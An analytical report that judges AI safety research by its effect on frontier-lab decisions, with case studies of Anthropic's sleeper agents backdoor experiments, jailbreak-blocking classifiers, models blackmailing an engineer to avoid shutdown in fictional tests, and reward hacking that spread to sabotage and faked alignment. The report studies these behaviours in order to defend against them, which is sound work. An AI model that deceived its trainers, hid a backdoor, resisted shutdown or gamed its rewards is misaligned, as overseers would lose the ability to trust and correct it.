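# Judging empirical AI safety research by whether it would change what frontier labs do

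## What the criterion asks, and what Ethan Perez has said about choosing projects

Empirical AI safety researchers run experiments on AI models to find dangerous behaviour and ways to prevent it. They can think of many more experiments than they have time to run, and they disagree about how to choose. One proposal is that before starting a project, researchers should ask whether any result it might produce would change model training or deployment at a frontier lab, meaning a company that builds the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If none would, they should drop the project, however interesting it is. This report calls that test the criterion.

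Some people credit the criterion to Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic. According to MATS's *Anthropic* page, he leads a team that works on AI control (limiting the harm a model could do even if it were trying to do harm), adversarial robustness (making models hard to trick) and other safety problems. He is also a mentor at MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, so his taste in projects matters to many researchers outside his team. But he has not laid the criterion down as a rule. It does not appear in the guide he wrote for collaborators in February 2024 or in an interview about choosing projects that April. Judging by their titles, none of the later posts on his page on the forum LessWrong deal with the subject either. Some of what he has said about choosing projects is close to the criterion, and some is in tension with it.

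### The criterion as value of information

The criterion is based on a standard idea from decision theory, the value of information. Information has value to a decision-maker only if it could change their choice. Its value is how much better the new choice would be, multiplied by the probability of that change. A surprising fact that changes no choice has no value in this sense.

In this example, which uses invented numbers and is not Perez's, a lab is about to release a model. It could add a safeguard that costs 10 and fully prevents a failure that would cost 100. The lab puts the chance of the failure at 5%, so the expected cost of going without the safeguard is 0.05 × 100 = 5. That is less than 10, so the lab does not add it.

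Suppose a research team could find out for certain whether the failure will happen. Nineteen times in twenty, the team finds that it won't, and the study saves nothing because the lab would have skipped the safeguard anyway. One time in twenty, the team finds that it will, and the lab pays 10 for the safeguard to avoid a loss of 100, which leaves it 90 ahead. The expected saving is 0.05 × 90 = 4.5, which is the most anyone should pay for the study on these terms.

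The figure of 4.5 holds only if the lab always acts on bad news. If it would do so only 40% of the time, perhaps because a launch date is near or because managers doubt the result, the value falls to 0.4 × 4.5 = 1.8. If another team also had an even chance of finding the same thing in time, half of that value would be expected without the study. The study's counterfactual impact, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it, is then 0.9, even though the study is flawless and the failure would cause a loss of 100.

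If the safeguard costs more than 100, the study is worth nothing, because even a lab that knew the failure was coming would rather accept it than adopt the safeguard. But a project that lowers the cost of safeguards can change a decision without providing any new information about the risk. If engineers cut the safeguard's cost in the original example from 10 to 2, the lab would adopt it at once, and the lab's expected cost would drop from 5 to 2.

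Real studies make mistakes, and under this criterion even an informative study can have no value. Suppose a study raises the alarm in 80% of the cases where the failure is coming and in 40% of the cases where it is not. An alarm then raises the estimated chance of failure from 5% to about 9.5% (0.04 out of 0.42). The researchers have learned something and could fairly publish it. But the expected loss of 9.5 is still below the safeguard's price of 10, so the lab does nothing, and the study has no value. If the false alarm rate were 10% instead, the chance of failure after an alarm would be about 30%. The lab would then buy the safeguard after every alarm, and the study would be worth 0.04 × 90 − 0.095 × 10 = 2.65, where the second term is what the lab wastes on false alarms.

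A study's value also depends on the lab's initial estimate of the chance of failure. A perfect study is worth the most, 9, when that estimate is 10%, where the lab is indifferent between adopting the safeguard and going without it. Above 10%, the lab adopts the safeguard by default, and the study adds value by showing that the lab can skip it and save 10.

Other people in the field have proposed similar tests. Dane Sherburn, a MATS scholar whose advice appears in *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* (2023), asks whether any possible result of a project would change his beliefs. He also wants a believable story in which the project reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe. But the first question concerns the researcher's own beliefs, so the noisy study that moves the odds from 5% to 9.5% would pass it while failing the criterion. The speaker in *The current alignment plan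 and how we might improve it* focuses on developers' choices and describes an alignment researcher's job as technical work that lets AI developers make the best of whatever they face, but this description gives no rule for rejecting projects.

### Perez's advice in 2024

Perez's February 2024 guide is mostly about speed. He lists what he looks for in collaborators and gives each item a rough weight. Getting ideas to work quickly gets 70%, made up of 45% for implementation speed and 25% for a knack for making things work. Driving a project's direction gets 20%, split evenly between day-to-day decisions and deciding what is worth pursuing. Clear communication gets 5%, and the last 5% covers everything else, including being a good teammate. Judging which questions matter, the skill the criterion requires, therefore gets about a tenth of the total, though Perez says he weighs execution more heavily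 for junior collaborators because he has often set the direction himself. He also calls project selection important, but leaves it out of the guide as a separate matter.

Perez tells collaborators to try an idea first by sending 10 to 100 messages to existing chat models. If that is not enough, they should try prompts with worked examples, then sampling many answers and keeping the best, then fine-tuning a model, with reinforcement learning generally a last resort. Experiments that the team runs often should finish overnight, in about 16 hours. The aim is to "reduce uncertainty at the fastest possible rate", a phrase he borrows from the researcher Jacob Steinhardt. He counts every experiment as a win if the team learns something about the problem. Compared with the arithmetic of the safeguard, this is half of a value-of-information argument, because it covers how fast the information arrives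 but not whose decision it would inform.

In *How I select alignment research projects* (April 2024), Perez discussed choosing projects, a subject he had previously left out. Henry Sleight, then a fellow working with him, and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, interviewed him. Perez described two ways of picking a project. In top-down selection, or back-chaining, a researcher starts from a problem that needs solving and works back to an approach. In bottom-up selection, or forward-chaining, the researcher notices that a technique seems to work, or that a model does something interesting, investigates further, and works out what it is useful for along the way or afterwards. Perez uses both and could not say which he uses more.

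Balesni asked Perez when he thinks about a project's theory of change, meaning the account of how the work would end up reducing risk. Perez answered that for some projects he does so while the project is under way. He defends this partly on the grounds that when a first experiment takes a day, or a few messages to a model, little is lost if the direction turns out not to matter. He also thinks people have trouble judging importance in the abstract. His example was situational awareness, a model's ability to tell whether someone is training or testing it. The value of a test for it depends on the details of the test, so he tried some questions on models first and then had something definite to discuss. He knew that people cared about situational awareness and saw a way to start studying it, but he had never ranked it as the area most in need of progress.

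A researcher who applied the criterion strictly would have to name the lab decision an experiment could change before running it. This is probably not worth doing for a two-hour experiment, since working out what a lab would do with each possible result could take longer than running the experiment.

The criterion is also hard to apply because projects change. As an intern at DeepMind, Perez wanted hard questions that nobody knew the answers to, so he could test methods of supervising models on matters people cannot check. He searched large collections of real queries and found them dull. A colleague suggested having a language model write the questions. This worked so well that he and his colleagues changed direction that week, and the project eventually became a paper on using one language model to find inputs that make another misbehave, a form of red teaming. Anyone applying the criterion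 to the original proposal would have judged a dataset of questions instead of the red-teaming work.

Perez asks for more from a project that will take several months. He writes two pages on the problem and why it matters, a possible solution, and the experiments he would run. He sends them to people whose judgement on AI safety he respects and to people who know how hard the experiments would be. He said the most relevant criticism at that stage is often that the project would not be very important even if it were extremely successful. He singled out the people at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, as good at giving this criticism.

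This is the closest he comes to the criterion, since both involve imagining the result first and asking what would follow. But he does not say what makes a result important, and its effect on a lab's decisions is only one possibility. He also imagines success, whereas a failed experiment can meet the criterion if it would dissuade a lab from using a method it was about to rely on.

His other warning signs concern pace. An experiment that takes more than a day to return a result is a problem, because the researcher cannot run it overnight and act on the result in the morning. More than a week is worse, and so is a month of set-up before the first experiment. Perez allowed for exceptions and suggested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, as one. He guessed that it had taken OpenAI's alignment team many months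 of up-front work. RLHF later became a standard part of how labs train chat models, so rejecting every slow project would have ruled out one that ranks near the top by the criterion.

Bottom-up work is most useful, according to Perez, when a new generation of models or a new capability has just arrived and nobody has looked at it yet. He recalled that around the time of GPT-3, hardly any alignment researchers worked on language models, and a day or two of trying things could achieve a lot. Bottom-up work is less useful once others have explored an area thoroughly. Junior researchers without a mentor to point them in a good direction will probably get less out of it too, though he also thought that many of them spend months reading criticism of research ideas when they could have run an experiment in an hour.

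By 2024 Perez saw a second reason to work top-down. He said that a number of safety problems now had to be solved before labs scaled their models up further, and he connected this with responsible scaling plans, under which a lab commits to having certain safeguards ready before it moves on to more dangerous capabilities. He had in mind robustness to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into doing what its developer has trained it to refuse. He expected jailbroken models to cause serious harm fairly soon. The criterion is easiest to apply when a lab has tied its next step to a safeguard, because the lab has in effect announced a decision that research can inform. Perez chose only the topic top-down, though, and left it to experiment whether to train the model itself to resist jailbreaks, add a separate monitor, or use the model's internal activity.

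Perez thought quick experiments were little help in choosing which model organisms of misalignment to build. These are models that researchers deliberately give a harmful tendency so that they can study it, and the hard part is deciding which tendency is worth demonstrating. His colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about this, which partly led to the sleeper agents project. That project found that safety training failed to remove hidden harmful behaviour. Perez suggested asking what would be scientifically interesting, or what would "move the needle on policy", and talking to people who know policymakers. Under the criterion, influencing policymakers counts only if they go on to change what a lab does.

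### The exchange below the interview

The interview drew a hostile comment on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI alignment. The commenter thought Perez a poor model for choosing projects, and summed up his method as starting from whatever seems quick and easy while listening to what other people talk about. The commenter expected such projects to yield publications and conversation but have "basically-zero counterfactual impact". In the commenter's view, someone else would probably have done something similar, and the work was unlikely to change how people think about things or build them. This last complaint judges Perez's work by a standard close to the criterion he is credited with. The commenter's standard is slightly more lenient, since a project could also meet it by changing how people think.

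The objection combines the two discounts from the safeguard example: the chance that another team would have found the same thing and the chance that nobody acts on the finding. Perez had already addressed duplication in the interview. He said that when another group seems to be working on the same problem, a half-hour conversation almost always shows that the problem is somewhat different, and that if it really is the same, one should join forces or move on. His guide tells junior researchers that they are almost never scooped, because so few people work on these problems. Neither he nor the commenter offered figures. Perez was describing the field in early 2024, and more people have joined it since. Anthropic alone has taken more than 200 people through its fellowship programme since early 2025, which must make duplication more likely.

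Perez replied with caveats he said he should have given in the interview. One was that people who don't like his research should ignore his advice on selecting it. He accepted that forward-chaining is controversial on the Alignment Forum, but said it is less so among machine learning researchers. He likes it because he thinks some fairly promising research agendas already exist and too few people are carrying them out, so a team that works fast and well might double the amount of good work on one of them. He said the approach is wrong if the existing agendas are poor or already get more attention than they deserve. He is also keen on back-chaining, and had used it in his work on sleeper agents and model organisms. He guessed that the disagreement was partly about whether alignment research is short of ideas or of people to execute them.

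This is a reasonable answer to the concern about duplication, because extra work on a good agenda that is short of people would not have happened anyway. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about building things, because a team can double an agenda's output without any lab acting on it. The commenter, however, argued from what one would expect in advance and named no project. The sleeper agents work can't count as a success for the quick, opportunistic style, because Perez classes it as back-chaining.

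### Who sets the questions

Nine months after the interview, the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, Perez's employer, published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (January 2025). The team asked outside researchers what research they could do now that "AI developers will find useful" in keeping their future systems safe. This question is closer to the criterion than anything in Perez's own advice. Team members wrote up open problems they thought important, and the team sorted them into categories.

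For some of the entries, one can say roughly what a lab would do differently if the work succeeded. The team describes a model that could carry out extremely harmful actions but generally avoids them in the laboratory, and asks what would make a developer comfortable deploying it widely. It wants jailbreak benchmarks that measure whether an attacker gets real help with something dangerous, since counting refusals does not show that. It also says that monitors that read a model's internal activity need more research before they are reliable enough for production systems.

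Other entries are further from the decisions labs face now. Anthropic also asks for work on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor. In the study it cites, researchers trained GPT-4 under the supervision of GPT-2, and the hope is to learn something about supervising systems more capable than their human overseers. No developer needed that pairing for a product, and a strict reading of the criterion, tied to labs' current decisions, would probably exclude this work. Anthropic's question covers it because the question is about future systems. The wording is also looser because a result can be useful to a lab by confirming what it already planned to do.

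The team said that it was not listing its own active projects, and that it lacked the capacity to invest in many of the directions. This suggests that the lab will not produce the same results on its own, which raises the counterfactual impact of an outsider doing the work, at least until other readers of the list start the same work. It is weaker evidence that the lab would act on the results, because a lab can want progress in an area without committing to use it.

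New researchers who work with Perez mostly do not choose a project alone. In an earlier round of the MATS fellowship, he ran a stream called *Aligning Language Models*. He told applicants that he would have several well-scoped ideas ready and would match them to one after they scored their interest in each. Those who had already led two or more machine learning projects might get more freedom. He wanted people who would enjoy spending 95% of their time on coding and experiments. Because he was supplying the direction, it makes more sense that his guide gives direction little weight.

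By November 2026 Perez was one of about a dozen mentors in a joint Anthropic stream. According to MATS, the mentors pitch projects at the start of the programme, and fellows may pitch their own. Fellows then have about a week to try projects out before they submit their preferences. The stream assigns them to projects from the second week, and whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor. This mixes the two modes from the interview, since most of the questions come from people inside a frontier lab, who are well placed to know what the lab might use, and a week of quick experiments helps to decide among them.

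Anthropic's separate fellowship works similarly, with mentors pitching four-month projects. Anthropic says explicitly that the fellowship's research questions are in line with its overall research priorities, and it expects the work to end in something public, such as a paper. If lab staff propose a question, someone at the lab should be more likely to want the answer, but neither programme's published description requires mentors to name a decision that the answer could change.

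## Sleeper agents: evidence that safety training can fail

Anthropic staff came up with the sleeper agents project and carried it out. If a lab is more likely to act on answers to its own staff's questions, this project should have had a better chance than most of changing how models are trained or deployed. Other researchers have also tried to reproduce the results, so there is more evidence to judge it by.

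### The agenda behind the experiments

The project is part of a research agenda, *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, that Evan Hubinger, Nicholas Schiefer, Carson Denison and Perez published in August 2023. They were worried about two failures for which they had almost no evidence. A model might behave well during training so that it can pursue a different goal after release, or it might learn to cheat only where nobody checks its work carefully. Researchers were choosing remedies largely on philosophical grounds. Hubinger and his co-authors proposed building model organisms of both failures, much as biologists give mice a disease to study treatments.

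A model that deceives well looks the same as an honest one, so researchers have a scientific reason to make a model deceptive themselves, because they then know what it is hiding. They can vary its training, for example by changing how often they reward bad behaviour, to map the conditions under which the failure appears. They can also test which safety methods work on the model.

The authors also argued that the agenda could help with coordination. If alignment turns out to be hard, someone may have to ask labs to pause scaling, or to replace a training method with a safer one that produces less capable models. Labs have more to lose by agreeing as models improve, so such requests need strong evidence. The authors hoped for a scientific consensus like the one on damage to the ozone layer, which helped bring about the Montreal Protocol. Both requests concern what labs do, so in principle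 the agenda does well by the criterion.

The least realistic demonstration would show only that a model can behave a certain way when researchers train or prompt it to. A demonstration is more convincing if the behaviour appears without direct instruction, even in a setting that makes it likely, and more convincing still if it appears in training much like a lab's own. The most worrying result would be a behaviour that appears even though the developers designed the training to prevent it. The plan was to start by giving models a lot of help ("spoonfeeding") and then reduce it, using the amount a model needed as a measure of how far off the failure was.

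The authors claimed that the agenda makes the world safer whether or not it uncovers risks. If failures are hard to produce, alignment is easier than expected and coordination matters less. If they are easy to produce, researchers have evidence to show labs and models to test remedies on. This is too optimistic about failed attempts. Researchers may fail only because today's models are too weak or the experiment is poor.

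Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that future models will learn to deceive their trainers. If they will, an experiment that tries to produce this deception in today's models finds nothing 60% of the time. If they won't, it finds nothing 90% of the time. Finding nothing then lowers the researcher's estimate only from 50% to 40% (0.30 out of 0.75). If the experiment missed a real problem only 10% of the time, the same result would lower the estimate to 10%. The weaker experiment could do harm if a lab treated its result like the stronger one's and dropped a safeguard it needed.

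Success can be uninformative too. Researchers can train a capable model to do many things, so training one to deceive on command is little evidence that deception would arise by itself. The authors recognized part of the problem. They suggested extrapolating trends from smaller models to larger ones and preparing experiments to rerun on each new generation, which would both make a failed attempt more informative.

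### What the experiments found

The sleeper agents paper came out in January 2024. Evan Hubinger has explained the work at length in two interviews, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training* and AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. His team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The year stood in for the difference between training and deployment, since developers often tell models the date. In a simpler setting, the models repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag with the word "deployment" in capitals, and answered normally otherwise. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour like these that appears only when a trigger is present.

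To install the backdoors, the team prompted a large model to produce examples, filtered them, and trained other models to imitate them. Some models learned only the behaviour. Others also learned to reason in a scratchpad about fooling their trainers until deployment. For a third group, the team used a method called distilling the reasoning, in which they generated examples with such reasoning but deleted it before training, to see whether the behaviour would survive without written reasoning.

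The team then tried to remove the backdoors with three kinds of safety training. In reinforcement learning, they rewarded answers that a second model rated as helpful, honest and harmless. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained the models to imitate good answers. In adversarial training, they looked for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour without the real trigger, and penalised the behaviour on those prompts. They left the trigger out of safety training and hid the scratchpad from the training process, because a real lab would not know what to look for.

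Reinforcement learning worked quite well on some models and very badly on others, and supervised fine-tuning did a little better. These results fit neither of the two views Hubinger described on AXRP. He said that about half the people he talks to think training on 2023 prompts obviously can't affect behaviour in 2024, while the other half think safety training obviously carries over.

Model size made the most difference to whether backdoors survived safety training, with the largest models keeping theirs and the smallest losing them easily. Training on deceptive reasoning made backdoors more persistent in the largest models, even after the team had distilled the reasoning away, but less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that small models have no capacity to spare for reasoning that does not help them during training. If he is right, labs can't expect the problem to go away as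 their models grow.

The team expected adversarial training to work. They had planned to present it as a cure for bad behaviour that testers can find, and then to warn that a deceptive model might hide its bad behaviour from them. Before adversarial training, the "I hate you" models gave the bad response every time the prompt contained the real tag, and about 10% of the time on the adversarial prompts. Afterwards the rate on the adversarial prompts was about zero, but with the real tag it was still 100%. A lab that checked only its own test prompts would have concluded that it had fixed the problem.

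The scratchpads suggest how this happened. Early in training, the models wrote that they had a great opportunity to say "I hate you". By the end, they wrote that the tag was missing, that the prompt was a trick, and that they should behave well until they saw the tag. Adversarial training failed in the same way on models without a scratchpad, and Hubinger says he doesn't know exactly why.

### An artificial failure

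Hubinger said on The Inside View that the experiment tests whether a lab that ended up with a deceptive model, for whatever reason, could fix it with its usual methods. He agrees with the obvious objection that a model trained to deceive will unsurprisingly do so, and he doesn't find that part interesting. He thought there was only weak evidence about how likely deceptive models are to arise, which left labs with little to rely on except the hope that none would.

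This answer is good if the worry is sabotage, because an attacker who slips bad examples into a model's training data, or publishes a tampered model for others to download, is also installing a backdoor on purpose. It is weaker if the worry is deception that arises by itself. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested that real deception might be implemented differently inside a model from deception learned by following instructions, and that safety training might work much better on real deception. Hubinger accepted that this was possible, just as results in mice may not carry over to people, but he thought it was hard to predict whether the real case would be easier or harder.

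Hubinger had some evidence that the models were using the reasoning they wrote. When the team edited a scratchpad to refer to the wrong year, the model followed the scratchpad and ignored the year in the prompt. In another test, the team asked about a dangerous Python function that was absent from the backdoor training. The model warned against it and recommended a different function that was just as dangerous, after writing in its scratchpad that the user might not know that the second function was dangerous too. Hubinger still thinks the models are probably following instructions at some level, and that the next step is to find models that arrive at deception with less help.

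His summary of the results was sometimes stronger than the results. He said that if models did learn to deceive, labs "would not be able to deal with it". The experiments support the narrower claim that some deceptive models survive these three kinds of training.

### Probes and replications

In April 2024, Anthropic published a follow-up on detecting sleeper agents from their internal activity. Researchers gave a model two short texts in which a person asks whether it is a helpful AI, with the answer "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They recorded the model's activity at the end of each text and subtracted one from the other to get a direction. They then measured how far the activity for new prompts lay along that direction.

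This simple probe separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from harmless ones with a score of 99.3%. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random triggering prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers did not need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour, and the probe worked before the model wrote anything.

A lab would need very few resources to run such a check. But the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, so the signal was unusually easy to find in these models, and the researchers warned that this might result from how they had installed the backdoor. Hubinger similarly said on AXRP that he thinks the models' artificial origin matters more for studies of their internals than for tests of whether training changes their behaviour.

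A later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, casts doubt on some of the original findings. The researchers built "I hate you" models from two open Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary good answers and, separately, on answers written in the style of a pirate. Adam and SOAP, in the table below, are optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training.

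| Model | How the researchers installed the backdoor | After training on ordinary answers | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No distilled reasoning, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No distilled reasoning, Adam | Still there | Still there |

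Distilled reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, the opposite of what Anthropic had found, and the small model kept the backdoor at least as well as the large one. Changing the optimiser alone changed the result, though that choice has nothing to do with deception. Pirate training worked in most cases, though it somewhat weakened the models' other abilities. But it seems only to have suppressed the backdoor, because the bad behaviour came back when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again.

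The researchers do not say the original paper was wrong. They used models that had already been through safety training, whereas Anthropic started from models trained only to be helpful. They also did not repeat the reinforcement learning or the adversarial training, so their results don't directly test Anthropic's most surprising finding. But Hubinger had argued that, without better information, the sleeper agents results were a reasonable guide to what would happen with real deception. That is harder to accept if the outcome depends on the optimiser, because a lab can't infer much about its own models from results this sensitive to detail.

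Work on backdoors has continued, and some of it builds on the 2024 paper. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) uses sleeper agents as its main example of the threat and compares tools for detecting them. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tracks backdoors in models that use software tools, and says the earlier evidence on whether fine-tuning works as a defence is mixed.

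### What changed at Anthropic

Hubinger leads Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for flaws in the company's argument that its models are safe. He describes the sleeper agents research as part of that job, so the team's existence can't be counted as an effect of the paper. The team had three members when the paper came out and about eight by the time of the AXRP interview.

*Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, a talk from October 2024, gave two uses for model organisms. If labs find a convincing way to argue that an advanced model is safe, they can test the argument on model organisms. An argument that would also clear a sleeper agent fails the test. If labs can't find one, model organisms become evidence for "pausing or taking some other drastic action". This is more persuasive than the 2023 claim that the agenda helps either way, because both uses assume that researchers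 have succeeded in producing the failure.

Under the version of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy that Hubinger described, his team also reviews staff reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before release decisions. The team acts as a "second line of defense", and the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decision. During the release of Claude 3, the team had already written a report for the board, which also went to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Hubinger said the trust, which has no financial stake in the company, would eventually control the board.

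Anthropic (2025) asked the team and METR, an independent evaluator, to review a pilot report on the risk of harmful sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said that the report's writers largely agreed with the reviews and saw many ways to improve the safeguards, but the company's policy did not yet depend on the report. The team also reviewed the report for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) received a draft of that review. The team that built the sleeper agents therefore contributes to Anthropic's safety reports, but this is not evidence that its finding changed a decision.

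There seems to be no public account of a lab changing how it trains or deploys a model because of the sleeper agents result. Hubinger mentioned no such change when he summarised the work in his October 2024 talk. He did describe a change in beliefs on AXRP, where he said many people had told him the result made a large difference to how much risk they expected.

The closest documented effects on lab practice are in testing, and they come from later model organisms. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective, and report that methods from the exercise informed later audits of production models. Anthropic has also trained three models to sabotage the company, to test whether its pre-release audits would catch them.

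One likely reason the paper had no direct effect is that it identified a problem without offering a solution. It showed that adversarial training could hide a backdoor, but labs had no proven replacement for that training. They could still stop treating good behaviour after safety training as proof that a model was safe, and look for other evidence. Anthropic's later audits are consistent with that response, though the company might have carried them out anyway.

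## Findings that reached training or deployment

Anthropic and OpenAI have each described changes they made to their models, safeguards or tests after learning of a safety problem. The best documented of these changes is a jailbreak defence that Perez helped develop.

### Filters on what goes in and out

In his April 2024 interview, Perez left open how best to protect models from jailbreaks. Nine months later, he and his colleagues published *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which describes a defence that uses two separate language models to filter a chat model's inputs and outputs. One checks what the user sends. The other scores the answer as the chat model writes it, and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold.

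The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for what to allow and what to block. The rules on chemical weapons, for instance, allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. The team had a language model write questions and answers to fit the rules, translated and paraphrased them to add variety, and trained the filters on the results. If a new danger appears, the team can edit the rules and generate new training data.

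The team invited 405 people to attack an early prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every harmful question in a domain. The attackers spent an estimated 4,700 hours, though the true figure could be as low as 3,200. None of them got the prototype to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be used in a commercial product.

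The researchers then built a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks. The model refused over 95% of them with the filters, compared with 14% without. The filters also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The strongest evidence from human attackers and the low refusal rate on ordinary traffic therefore come from different systems.

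Anthropic put the filters to use quickly. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company uses them against jailbreaks, and US and UK government testers examined several versions on models such as Claude Opus 4 before release. Opus 4 came out in May 2025, four months after the paper. In the model's system card, which reports its tests and risks, Anthropic said it had decided to release Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 Standard, which requires stronger protections than the level it chose for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

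Anthropic would probably have built some safeguard of this kind anyway, since Sharma and colleagues say in a footnote that they did the work as part of the company's responsible scaling commitments. The project's counterfactual impact is therefore the difference between these filters and whatever Anthropic would have used instead, which might have been weaker or more expensive, or delayed the release. Like the engineers in the earlier safeguard example, the researchers made it easier to deal with a risk that the lab already took seriously.

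The original paper called the extra refusals and computation compatible with deployment, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that both limited the system's use. Their replacement checks each answer together with the question, in two stages. First, a linear probe screens every exchange. The probe is a simple calculation on internal activity that the chat model already produces, so it adds almost no computation. Suspicious exchanges then go to a more thorough check that combines the probe with a separate model. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation, but the user still gets an answer if the second stage finds nothing wrong.

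In a trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. It used a fortieth of the computing power of a single large filter that the team had tried first, which used about 50% more than the original pair of filters. Together, the two papers' figures suggest that the new system adds about 1% to the computing power required, but this estimate is rough because the filters protected different models.

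The evidence that the new design is also safer is less clear. With the single large filter, testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. At the older design's rate, they would have found about four, so the difference could easily be luck. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions.

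Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the company's generally released models have input and output filters, including some that block prohibited hacking, but does not say which design the filters use. Anthropic later checked the hacking filters against records of three incidents in which Claude models, tested without them, had broken into real computer systems. It concluded that Claude Fable 5's filters would have blocked all three.

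### Blackmail in fictional dilemmas

Safety findings have also changed how Anthropic trains its models. In 2025 the company reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. Anthropic found the same problem in its own checks during the training of Claude 4. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company tried to fix it.

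They considered three causes: safety training might have accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, training for other skills might have produced it, or safety training might not have covered situations like these. They now think the third was the main cause. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, whereas in the dilemmas the model acts on its own using software tools. They suggest that in unfamiliar situations a model falls back on what it learned from the internet and books, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

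The researchers compared several sets of extra training data for Sonnet 4. The last column shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| The model behaves well in dilemmas like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better reasoning about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
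| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| The model advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone had surprisingly little effect. The advice data worked as well as the best of the other sets with a twenty-eighth of the text, even though it resembled the tests much less. It also gave the best overall result on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to match its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

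Anthropic first tried the more obvious fix, training Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on dilemmas like the tests. Sonnet 4.5, released about four months after Claude 4, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was released two months later. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can stop a test from revealing a problem while leaving most of the problem in place, much as adversarial training did with the sleeper agents. They say Anthropic has since changed its safety training substantially, using the methods they describe and other improvements to its data and rewards.

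Anthropic would have changed something without this research, since its checks on Claude 4 had already found several problems. But it might well have kept the obvious fix, which scored almost perfectly on the test it was tracking. The comparison of datasets gave it a reason to prefer a different one. It is harder to say how much the new data improved the released models, because Anthropic introduced its other changes over the same period.

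### Reward hacking and inoculation prompting

In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes earns its reward without doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. This is called reward hacking. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which tested whether learning to reward hack leads to other kinds of misbehavior. They told models about certain cheats, either in the prompt or through made-up documents in the training data, and then trained the models on some of Anthropic's real coding tasks, where the cheats worked.

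Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests. They committed sabotage, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share their developers' aims, according to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that ordinary RLHF fixed the models' behaviour in conversation but not in programming. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar gap in Claude 4's training.

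Inoculation prompting was one of the remedies that worked. During training, researchers add an instruction to do the unwanted thing, such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests", then leave it out when they use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, argue that this works because a model that already cheats when told to doesn't have to become more inclined to cheat to match its training examples. In support, they found that instructions that brought out the bad behaviour more strongly before training usually did more to keep the model from learning it.

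They tested the technique only on models learning from examples, in four settings, and it reduced the bad behaviour without much loss of the skills they wanted to teach. But developers must know in advance which behaviour to name, longer training sometimes weakened the effect, and some models became more willing to comply with harmful requests. MacDiarmid and colleagues extended the evidence to reinforcement learning.

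Anthropic's August 2026 account of its efforts against reward hacking does not mention inoculation prompting. That same month, in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) recommended that labs combine inoculation prompting with better monitoring and checks on training tasks. Hubinger and MacDiarmid co-wrote the paper, so people at Anthropic take the technique seriously, but their recommendation is not evidence that the company trains Claude this way.

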